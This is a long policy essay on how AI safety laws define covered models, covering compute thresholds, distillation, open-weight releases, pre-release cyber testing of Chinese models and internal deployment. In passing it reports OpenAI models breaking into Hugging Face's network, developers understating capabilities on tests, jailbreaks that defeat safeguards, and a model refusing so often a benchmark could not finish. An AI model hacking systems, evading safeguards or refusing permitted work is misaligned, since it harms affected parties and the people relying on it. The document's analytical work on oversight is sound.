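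Whether the models fall outside SB 53 depends on whether Anthropic counted training compute the way the law does. The law includes later training, so a count of the first stage alone would not settle the question. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and the rest of the later training. If this second-hand report is right, the two counts agree on the largest items. They could still differ for any model Anthropic made by training an older one further, since California's total would include both rounds.

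On the likely reading, most of the year's Claude models are not "frontier models" under California's SB 53, so the law does not require transparency reports or a safety framework for them. Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer, because "most" leaves room for some models above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same LessWrong post, guesses that these include Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest. If so, the threshold catches the company's best models but misses the tier below, including some models that led the field when they came out.

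Anthropic has routinely published system cards for new Claude models, including small ones, so the public may lose little information in its case. The public does lose enforcement, because California can penalise a company for breaking its safety framework or misdescribing the risks of a frontier model, but not for shortcomings in a document it chose to publish about a non-frontier model.

None of this suggests that Anthropic kept its models small to escape the law, since efficient training saves money with or without it. McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it had recommended 10^25 for large developers. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. He also acknowledged that revealing the figures hurt Anthropic competitively.

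McCandlish blamed the compute threshold for SB 53's failure to cover the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the network of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply and that its author, state senator Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. The compute threshold may explain the gap, but SB 53 also treats loss of control of a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a network intrusion does not. A lower threshold alone might therefore not have brought the break-in under the law. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it a month after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

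### How California fixed the number

California Legislature's *SB 1047*, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model, including the compute threshold, every year by regulation. An earlier version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the legislature amended that version "to address opposition concerns" by removing this power, raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and excluding models below the compute threshold.

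The exclusion was therefore deliberate, and opponents of the bill sought it, but its present effect seems unintended. Legislators had foreseen risks from smaller companies and lagging models, but they apparently did not expect a frontier model from one of the largest companies to fall below the threshold.

In place of the attorney general's power, the Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended updates each year, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria but is hard to verify, because companies usually keep the figures secret and outsiders have to estimate them. Nesov had put the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, but after the disclosure reworked the estimate using a figure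 a quarter as large, which would put the models outside the law instead of inside it.

### Sixfold a year

Better data, model designs and training methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. The rate is hard to measure because benchmarks become too easy within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits many benchmarks and models to a single scale, so that even models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared. It estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

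At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take a sixth as many, about 1.7 × 10^25, in a year. In two years it will take about 2.8 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold as well as the American one. Heron used 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the American threshold, so its maker could build an equally dangerous successor under that threshold in less than five months. Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends, would delay the problem by about fifteen months.

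The two-year figure is less certain than the one-year figure. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. A method that makes a run of 10^26 operations four times as efficient might do almost nothing for a run a hundred times smaller. If much of the sixfold gain comes from such improvements, small developers will reach today's frontier later than the arithmetic implies. The disclosure doesn't depend on the forecast, because Anthropic had already trained its models.

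In 2025, much of the concern about fixed thresholds was that they would cover too many models. The law firm Orrick warned in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) of "scope creep" as computing power became cheaper and more models crossed the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to handle a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time.

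Both problems can get worse at the same time. As more companies can afford large training runs, the threshold covers more models that are ordinary for their time, while the most efficient companies build better models below it. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the ordinary models, but it would also let more capable ones escape review.

### Distillation

A developer can also save computation through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The larger model, or teacher, answers millions of questions, and the smaller one, the student, learns to imitate the answers. The student gets the benefit of the teacher's training without repeating it.

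Suppose Heron's maker uses 10^25 operations to train a student model on Heron's answers about microbiology. SB 53 counts the operations used on a model and on any earlier model that the developer modified to make it. The student is a new model, so on the natural reading its total is 10^25 and excludes Heron's 2 × 10^26. Unlike Heron, the student is therefore not a frontier model, even if it can explain most of the same steps for growing a pathogen. A different company could train such a student by buying access to Heron and collecting its answers. If that company had never started a large training run of its own, it would not even be a frontier developer.

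A review of the teacher reduces the danger, since a student can't easily learn what the teacher refuses to say. But nobody tested the student's own safeguards, if it has any. The EU's AI Act comes a little closer to addressing this. One of its recitals counts the computation spent on generating synthetic training data, which would include producing Heron's answers but not training Heron. The June 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act addressed distillation directly, covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

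### Other ways to draw the line

The obvious alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. Warner's July bill took this approach, as does the June order with its classified cyber benchmark. A capability definition doesn't become outdated as training gets cheaper, and it treats a distilled model like any other. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. If the developer runs that test, it in effect decides whether outsiders will see the model. The developer can get a low score without falsifying results, by making too few attempts or leaving on the safeguards that make the model refuse. If the government runs the test, every developer must submit every model, so the threshold saves no work.

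A two-stage rule would reduce the circularity. Developers would be required to run a short standard test on any model above a low compute threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, and report the score. A high score would trigger full outside review. The threshold would then only need to be low enough to include any plausibly dangerous model, because the developer of a harmless one would spend days on the test instead of months on a full review. The short test would still miss abilities that nobody had thought to test for.

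Pretraining loss is a possible compromise between measuring compute and measuring capability. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and developers can forecast it. Pachocki proposed it as a basis for limits that companies would adopt voluntarily, not as a legal definition. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it for a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of their skill at writing code and solving science problems, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities.

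A threshold can also be based on money, which is easier to audit. A revenue threshold exempts small companies, but it also exempts a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and has nothing to sell yet. Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses spending instead. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. It would cover the laboratory with nothing to sell, and it would cover Anthropic regardless of how much compute Anthropic used for training. It would miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model cheaply. Reason Foundation, which favours light regulation, objects that different definitions in every state would make compliance harder.

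A numerical threshold can be revised regularly and stay simple, but the revisions have to keep pace with the technology. If the Department of Technology recommends a new threshold in January 2027 and the governor signs it into law that autumn, it would normally take effect in January 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the threshold would by then be six times too high. An agency with the power SB 1047 would have created could act sooner, but unelected officials would then control the law's reach.

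European regulators can designate a particular model as covered even if no general rule covers it. To do so, they must know that the model exists and have evidence of what it can do. For a model below the compute threshold, much of that evidence will come from users after release. Designation also gives a company less warning than a published threshold does.

California may drop the compute threshold for its basic duties. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by his office in November, announces recommendations for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow" and for independent testing during training, development and deployment. Without a threshold, companies couldn't avoid the baseline standards by staying below it. But the legislature is unlikely to require the same tests of a two-person start-up as of OpenAI, and if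 it gave the start-up lighter duties, it would again have to decide where the heavier ones begin.

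## Does open-weight release escape review?

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. People who say that such models escape review may mean that the rules exempt them, or that reviewing a model is pointless once its weights are public. The first claim is largely right for the United States but largely wrong for the European Union. As for the second, critics are right that nobody can withdraw or repair a published model for all its users, but outsiders can study it more freely than a closed one.

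### The American and European exemptions

The White House framework of August 2026 reportedly leaves out open-weight models altogether. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said it would focus on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The framework's text is unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether the exemption has conditions, such as a limit on how capable an exempt model may be.

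The exemption looks deliberate. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet match the best closed ones, which gives an administration wary of heavy regulation a reason to exempt them.

The exemption changes little for now. The framework is voluntary, so an American company can decline testing without publishing any weights. The Chinese companies behind the strongest open models were unlikely to submit them to the NSA anyway. CAISI can also download any open model's weights and test it without asking the developer. The exemption would matter more if Congress made the framework compulsory without changing its scope, because a developer could then avoid a legal duty by publishing its weights.

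California's SB 53 has no such exemption. A developer that releases the weights of a model above the compute threshold is making the model available to third parties, and must therefore publish the same transparency report as the developer of a closed model.

The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but the exemption is narrow. The developer of a general-purpose model normally has to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. The Act waives both duties if the developer releases the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The waiver does not apply to models that carry systemic risk.

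The Act requires testing only for models with systemic risk, so the waiver exempts developers of other models from some paperwork but exempts no one from testing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that developers of open models with systemic risk must still test them, report incidents and protect against hacking. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But these obligations will be hard to enforce against someone who uploads an altered copy anonymously.

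European regulators also recognised that some duties fit open models badly. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the EU Code of Practice acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor misuse of a model that other people run. The Code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model.

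### What a developer gives up

A closed model runs on servers the developer controls, so the company can log or block a request, ban the user, change the model overnight or switch it off. Someone who downloads a model runs it on their own or rented machines, and the developer never sees the computation.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the loss of these controls as permanent. The developer can't recall the weights, because deleting the original file doesn't delete the copies. It can publish a repaired version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it. The developer can also train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, and copies keep that training, but AISI describes it as often easily reversible for anyone who has the weights.

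Open-weight release limits the strongest power in current rules, the European Commission's right to order a recall. The Commission could make a company take down its download page and could probably stop European firms from offering the model as a service, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 worked because Anthropic could shut off Mythos and Fable for everyone. Had Anthropic published the weights the week before, the same letter would have achieved very little. If Heron's maker had published its weights at launch, the government would have learned from the 25-day laboratory trial about a danger it could no longer prevent.

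Closed models have weaknesses too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tse and colleagues add that hosting companies see only a little of what their customers do, and that some let customers retrain a hosted model in ways that can override its safeguards. Closed models have an advantage because their developers can respond after someone finds a weakness.

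The size of the largest open models gives some protection against misuse. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum for running one of the leading Chinese models at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can handle. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. They add that this protection is incomplete, because one skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result, and less skilled people then only have to download it or find someone who hosts it.

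For an open model, the date the weights are released matters more than the launch date, because a review can delay or prevent the release only before the weights are out. After that, it can only inform people about a model already in circulation.

### GLM-5.2, tested after release

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, about three weeks later, and CAISI (2026) published a summary on 17 July. The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on their own servers, so they needed no agreement with Z.ai or help from it.

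One of the main tests was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 recent security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to taking control of it. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, about half the score of the best publicly available American models at the time. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out, with cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

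The assessment also contradicted Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming benchmark that CAISI had kept private so that the answers could not leak into training data.

The results on safeguards were mixed. The model refused most of the 30 plainly malicious requests CAISI gave it, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. But it never refused when they asked it to build working attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks, without stating a criminal purpose. It also answered more sensitive questions about biology, and in more detail, than the American models did. All of these tests used only prompts, and CAISI points out that a person who runs the model privately can bypass its safeguards however well they resist prompting.

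The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark. This result is compatible with CAISI's if SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's ten, included no stated criminal purpose. Z.ai had published no safety framework for the model, and CAISI found no company results on cyber abilities or safeguards to compare with its own.

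An earlier Chinese model also reached the public before outside researchers evaluated its safety. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that it was then among the best models of any kind at searching and browsing the web. Moonshot published no safety evaluation with the model. Outside researchers later published one, *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*.

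### Kimi K3, tested in an eleven-day gap

Moonshot instead launched its next major model, Kimi K3, as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. For eleven days, outsiders could use the model while Moonshot could still decide not to release the weights.

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in that interval. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the deadline. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it in 20 on average.

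The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is little evidence of how Kimi K3 would perform against a well-defended network. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

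These results are preliminary because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the tests the institutes could run, and the institutes based their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They reported nothing on biology. In a separate post that month, AISI said it would run its standard cyber tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public. The testers therefore expected better access after the release than before it, when their findings could still have influenced the decision to release.

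Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as planned (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). The announcement by Moonshot (月之暗面), *Kimi K3开放日*, invited everyone to download the model and build it into their own products. The assessment had placed Kimi K3 well behind models already on sale, so nothing in it clearly called for a delay. The episode shows that outsiders can test an open model at short notice before its release. How Moonshot would have responded to an alarming result is unknown, and no rule the institutes cited would have obliged it to act.

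### GLM-5.3, held back for two weeks

Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but voluntarily withheld the weights until 28 August, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.ai used the two weeks for additional safety evaluation.

GLM-5.3's benchmark scores explain Z.ai's caution. The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score, according to KIberblick, which reproduces the figures from the model's documentation. On another benchmark, which measures how well a model finds flaws rather than exploits them, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than the closed models Z.ai compared it with.

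| Model | Availability | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights, 16 June 2026 | 21.4% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | As above | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights, 27 July 2026 | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open weights, 28 August 2026 | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed, on general sale | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed, on general sale | 40.7% | CAISI |
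| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, selected organisations only | 57.2% | CAISI |

The two scores for GLM-5.2 show that the set-up can change a result by a few points, so small differences between rows with different testers mean little. In April, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous at hacking for general release. Less than five months later, if Z.ai's figure is about right, anyone could download a model with a similar score on this test.

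Outsiders examined GLM-5.3 before Z.ai released its weights. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), which uses Z.ai's former name, lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies among the participants in trials. In those trials, the model found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, more than 1,000 of them of medium or high severity. This work is useful and shows what the model can do for defenders. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Z.ai chose the participants and the reported results cover how many flaws the model found, not how easily a criminal could misuse it.

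*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds. Concordia later wrote a release framework with Z.ai, so it is not a neutral observer. The protections Z.ai described were screening for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights. Z.ai can run the screening and monitoring on its own service but cannot make anyone else do so.

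The licence adds one more check, but it covers few organisations. IT之家 reports that an organisation needs a security review only if its yearly revenue exceeds $10 billion and it wants to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. A small hosting company is therefore exempt, and a criminal would ignore the licence.

### How far open models lag behind

The case for exempting open models depends partly on how far they trail the best closed models. AISI estimated the lag in cyber abilities by finding the older closed model that each open model performed most like. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. These results put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models AISI tested through most of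 2025.

AISI thinks its method slightly underestimates open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also warns that the estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. GLM-5.3's reported scores suggest that open models matched it soon afterwards, at least on some tasks.

More recent estimates of the gap between open and closed models vary with the method. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. In December the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Because the two estimates measure different abilities, comparing them does not show whether the gap is widening or narrowing.

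The lag between closed and open models limits how much good a review of closed models can do. Suppose the government blocks Heron because of its pathogen instructions, while a rule exempts open models. If an open model with the same knowledge appears six months later, the block has delayed access to that knowledge by six months. That delay may be valuable, but reviewers do not control how long it lasts. AISI describes the lag as a preparation period, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

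It also undermines the idea that open models need no review because they are less capable than closed ones. A model can be dangerous even if others are more dangerous. Heron would give an amateur the same instructions whether it was the best model in the world or a year behind. An exemption for models below a stated level of ability would be easier to defend than one for every model with public weights.

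### Inspection and defence

Defenders of open models can accept all of this and still argue that openness is a form of external review, and a better one than review by a company's invitation. CAISI and SaferAI needed no invitation to examine GLM-5.2, and Z.ai could not limit what they tested or cut off their access. Researchers can also repeat each other's tests on exactly the same model, which is difficult when a company keeps updating its service.

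Access to a model's weights allows research that a chat window does not. To find out why a model behaves as it does, researchers need to examine its internal workings as well as its answers. AISI warns about the risks of open models, but says that some of its own safety research depends on having the weights.

Open-weight release also protects users. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and it can rely on the model remaining available. The June shutdown of Mythos and Fable could not have affected customers with their own copies.

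One weakness of the argument from inspection is that the inspection happens after release. Outsiders found the gaps in GLM-5.2's safeguards within weeks, but by then anyone who wanted an unprotected copy could have one. In ordinary open-source software, people find a flaw, the maintainers fix it and most users install the update. But people who downloaded GLM-5.2 for criminal purposes have no reason to install an update that makes it refuse their requests. Inspection after release is therefore better at improving the next model than at making the current one safe. Tse and colleagues, who favour openness, also say that its benefits for oversight depend on whether enough skilled people act on what they find.

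A second argument is that defenders need these models as much as attackers do. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July, when OpenAI's models broke into its network. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that systems that stop one attack can help fend off millions more. A model that rarely refuses cyber work has an advantage here, because a security team investigating a break-in asks many of the questions an intruder would ask.

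Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated. According to The Next Web, he told TechCrunch that attackers adapt faster and that a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. Zhang similarly argues that an attacker needs only one success while a defender has to guard every entrance, and cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards thinking AI would favour attackers in the short term.

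The Hugging Face case only partly supports Delangue. It shows that a technology company with skilled staff can defend itself with an open model, but most organisations lack such staff. It also does not show that the weights had to be available to everyone. A developer could give defenders a model early and keep it from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But the developer then decides who counts as a defender, and is unlikely to include a small firm in a poor country.

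Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with free ones. It now names safety as its main worry about open weights, whereas it used to emphasise the theft of its intellectual property. Z.ai and Hugging Face benefit when people use open models. These interests do not make the companies' arguments wrong, but they are a reason to prefer the institutes' measurements to any company's.

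### Marginal risk

The most careful defence of open release is based on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. On this view, if a new open model only offers what is already easy to get, withholding it deprives people of its benefits without protecting anyone.

The result depends heavily on what one counts as already available, as the case of Kimi K3 shows. Four closed models on public release had already completed "The Last Ones", two of them in more than half of their attempts. Compared with what those models could do, Kimi K3 added nothing. But the institutes had tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, and the public gets them with the safeguards on. For someone whom OpenAI or Anthropic would block, the realistic alternative in July was GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 of the simulated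 attack, while Kimi K3 reached step 17.

Zhang notes that such comparisons often lack an agreed baseline, and Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with what is already available. A developer who wants to release a model can usually find a baseline that makes the model look harmless.

Even with an honest baseline, small increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, warns of this. Tse and colleagues repeat the warning in their framework and add that every release may look acceptable on its own.

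Let R(0) be the risk today and R(n) the risk after the nth release. The marginal risk of that release is R(n) − R(n−1). When these differences are added over N releases, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving R(N) − R(0). A rule that caps the marginal risk of each release at 2 units therefore allows ten releases to add 20 units, and sets no limit on the total.

In the summer of 2026, the best score of an open model on ExploitBench rose from 24% to 54% in under eleven weeks. Kimi K3 scored 8 points more than GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 scored about 22 points more than Kimi K3. Each developer could point to the previous open model as its baseline, so the baseline could rise quickly. Z.ai reported the 54% score itself, and benchmark scores don't measure harm.

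Marginal risk can still be a useful idea. A regulator could measure every release against a baseline fixed at a set date, such as January 2026, as well as against the latest competitor. It could also raise the baseline as defences improve, rather than whenever someone publishes a stronger model. If software companies use AI to fix thousands of flaws, a given level of hacking ability becomes less dangerous, so an acceptable release can be more capable. According to Tse and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues also accept that the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk, but warn against approving releases one at a time without considering their combined risk.

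### Open models that passed a review first

Developers can review an open-weight model before releasing it. OpenAI did so in August 2025 for gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Its researchers adapted the larger model for biological and cyber misuse to find out what a capable and malicious user could get from it. Outside experts, including METR, reviewed the method before the release, but OpenAI ran the tests itself.

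According to Zhang's summary of the biology findings, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, then OpenAI's leading closed model, on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Two Chinese open models that were already available did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add to the biological capabilities of open models, but only slightly, and went ahead. The International AI Safety Report warns about this kind of marginal-risk argument, though OpenAI made the comparison openly and with data.

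Apertus 1.5 is a pair of models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a manual evaluation of every Apertus 1.5 release candidate. The evaluators checked whether a candidate was useful for weapons of mass destruction, hacking and child sexual abuse, among other harms. A single risk that was both likely and severe could block the release.

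The team also gave independent third parties early access to the models. Users can undo a model's refusals, so reviewers would have learned little from testing the version that refuses, and the team gave them versions without refusals as well. The team keeps the criteria secret because they could help criminals, but it offers its review report on request. People must accept an acceptable use policy before they download the finished models. This records their consent and lets the team send them updates, but it does not stop people from lying about how they will use the models.

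Apertus is an easier case than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. It is much less capable than the frontier, and Xu and colleagues say its limited ability is its main protection against malicious use. Human-written jailbreaks still worked on the smaller model in 31.5% of attempts. Public universities also have less to lose from a late launch than a company with shareholders. Apertus does show that a developer can give outsiders an unprotected version of a model before release and still release it openly. The institutes did not have that access with Kimi K3.

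### What proposed release frameworks would require

Two kinds of proposal would make such reviews routine. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, would let a developer publish a model's weights only if it had credible evidence that the risks were manageable. Otherwise, the developer would share the model more narrowly. They argue that without common standards, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

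The proposal puts the burden of proof on developers, and it is unclear whether any could meet it. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If the standard requires proof of safety, it amounts to a ban on open release at the frontier. A weaker standard, requiring only that reviewers search hard and find nothing alarming, would be useful only to the extent that the search was thorough.

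The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai in November 2026 is more detailed and sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish green-zone models in full. A yellow-zone model needs a restricted or gradual release, for example to approved researchers first, or through a hosted service while the developer considers publishing the weights. If a model crosses a red line, such as a defined level of help with biological weapons, the developer suspends the release.

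The framework sets a lower limit on dangerous abilities for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can add safeguards after the release. Developers have to assess the most dangerous version that a capable outsider could make from the model, and auditors need full access to the weights. Under the framework, whether a release is acceptable also depends on how well society can withstand misuse, so the judgment on the same model could change from year to year.

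Zhang would also have developers state, before testing begins, which attackers they have in mind, including their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A finding that Heron gives little help to a trained virologist does not show how much it helps an amateur, and a developer who chooses the attacker after seeing the results can choose one that makes the model look safe.

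The Concordia and Z.ai framework is weaker on outside review than its detail suggests. It calls for a third-party audit only when an open model exceeds the best closed models. A model that equals them needs standardised evaluations and shared safety guidance, and one well below them needs less still. The most capable models on AISI's cyber tests have always been closed, so by that measure no open model would yet have needed an audit, although Z.ai could hardly have ruled one out for GLM-5.3 given its own figures on finding flaws. Basing the audit requirement on a model's capabilities instead of its rank would remove the problem.

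The framework is also voluntary, and Z.ai would apply it to its own products. It cites the GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice but does not specify the model's zone or what result would have kept the weights private. If Graham Webster of Stanford is right that China's existing rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse, those rules would not fill this gap.

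Moonshot and Z.ai both launched a hosted service first and published the weights eleven to fourteen days later. A regulator could make such an interval mandatory, set a minimum length, and require developers to give testers the weights on the day the hosted service launches. Developers would still earn money from the hosted model while they waited. The regulator would need the power to extend the interval if testers found something serious, and the rule would bind only companies within the regulator's jurisdiction.

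For everyone else, the remaining point of control is the site that distributes the files. Tse and colleagues suggest that platforms such as Hugging Face could check the identity of people who download the most capable models. They concede that people who upload altered copies often drop the original restrictions. If a platform refused to host a model, the model would be harder to find, but users could still share the files with each other.

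## Should review reach models used only inside a company?

Unlike a developer that publishes a model's weights, one that keeps a model for its own staff retains control over it and most of the information about it. No law in force in the United States requires an outsider to examine a model before employees start using it, and how far the EU AI Act covers such use is unsettled. California requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks of such use, and New York will do so from January 2027.

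The case for more outside scrutiny is strong, because the most capable models spend weeks or months inside a company before anyone else sees them. The best timing is less clear. A single check at the start of internal use would miss much of what goes wrong later, and checking every new version would be unworkable because staff may change a model daily. It is more promising to review a model when the company gives it more access or relies on it for more work.

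### Why the strongest models stay inside first

Internal use begins when a company lets its own staff use a model for real work, and some models are never released. *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary (Pistillo, 2026), gives examples of models that staff used before the public did. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Anthropic gave employees successive versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during the later stages of training, and more employees used them over time. Pistillo also cites METR's May 2026 estimate that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

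Part of the delay is ordinary testing, but a model that can do the work of scarce engineers is also valuable before any customer pays for it. A company that uses its best model to build the next one gains time on its rivals. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and said that month that it had met the goal.

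Staff often work with a less restricted model than customers do. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Companies accept the risk because refusals hinder research and they know their employees. The public version of Heron, the invented model that can guide an amateur through growing a pathogen, might refuse to do so, but the helpful-only version would comply.

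Staff can also connect a model to things no customer's chatbot can access, such as the company's source code, the computers that launch training runs, and other AI systems. An employee with the right permissions can rewrite the model's standing instructions. The same weights can therefore pose different risks inside and outside the company, and reviewers may learn little about the internal risks by testing the public product.

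Kwon and Casper add that if a company uses its best model internally to design experiments and write training code, decisions about that model also affect what the public gets later, and when.

### Six weeks with Mythos Preview

Anthropic let staff use the first early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. It announced the model in April and restricted it to selected organisations. By then the model had been available internally for at least six weeks, according to the guide *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy).

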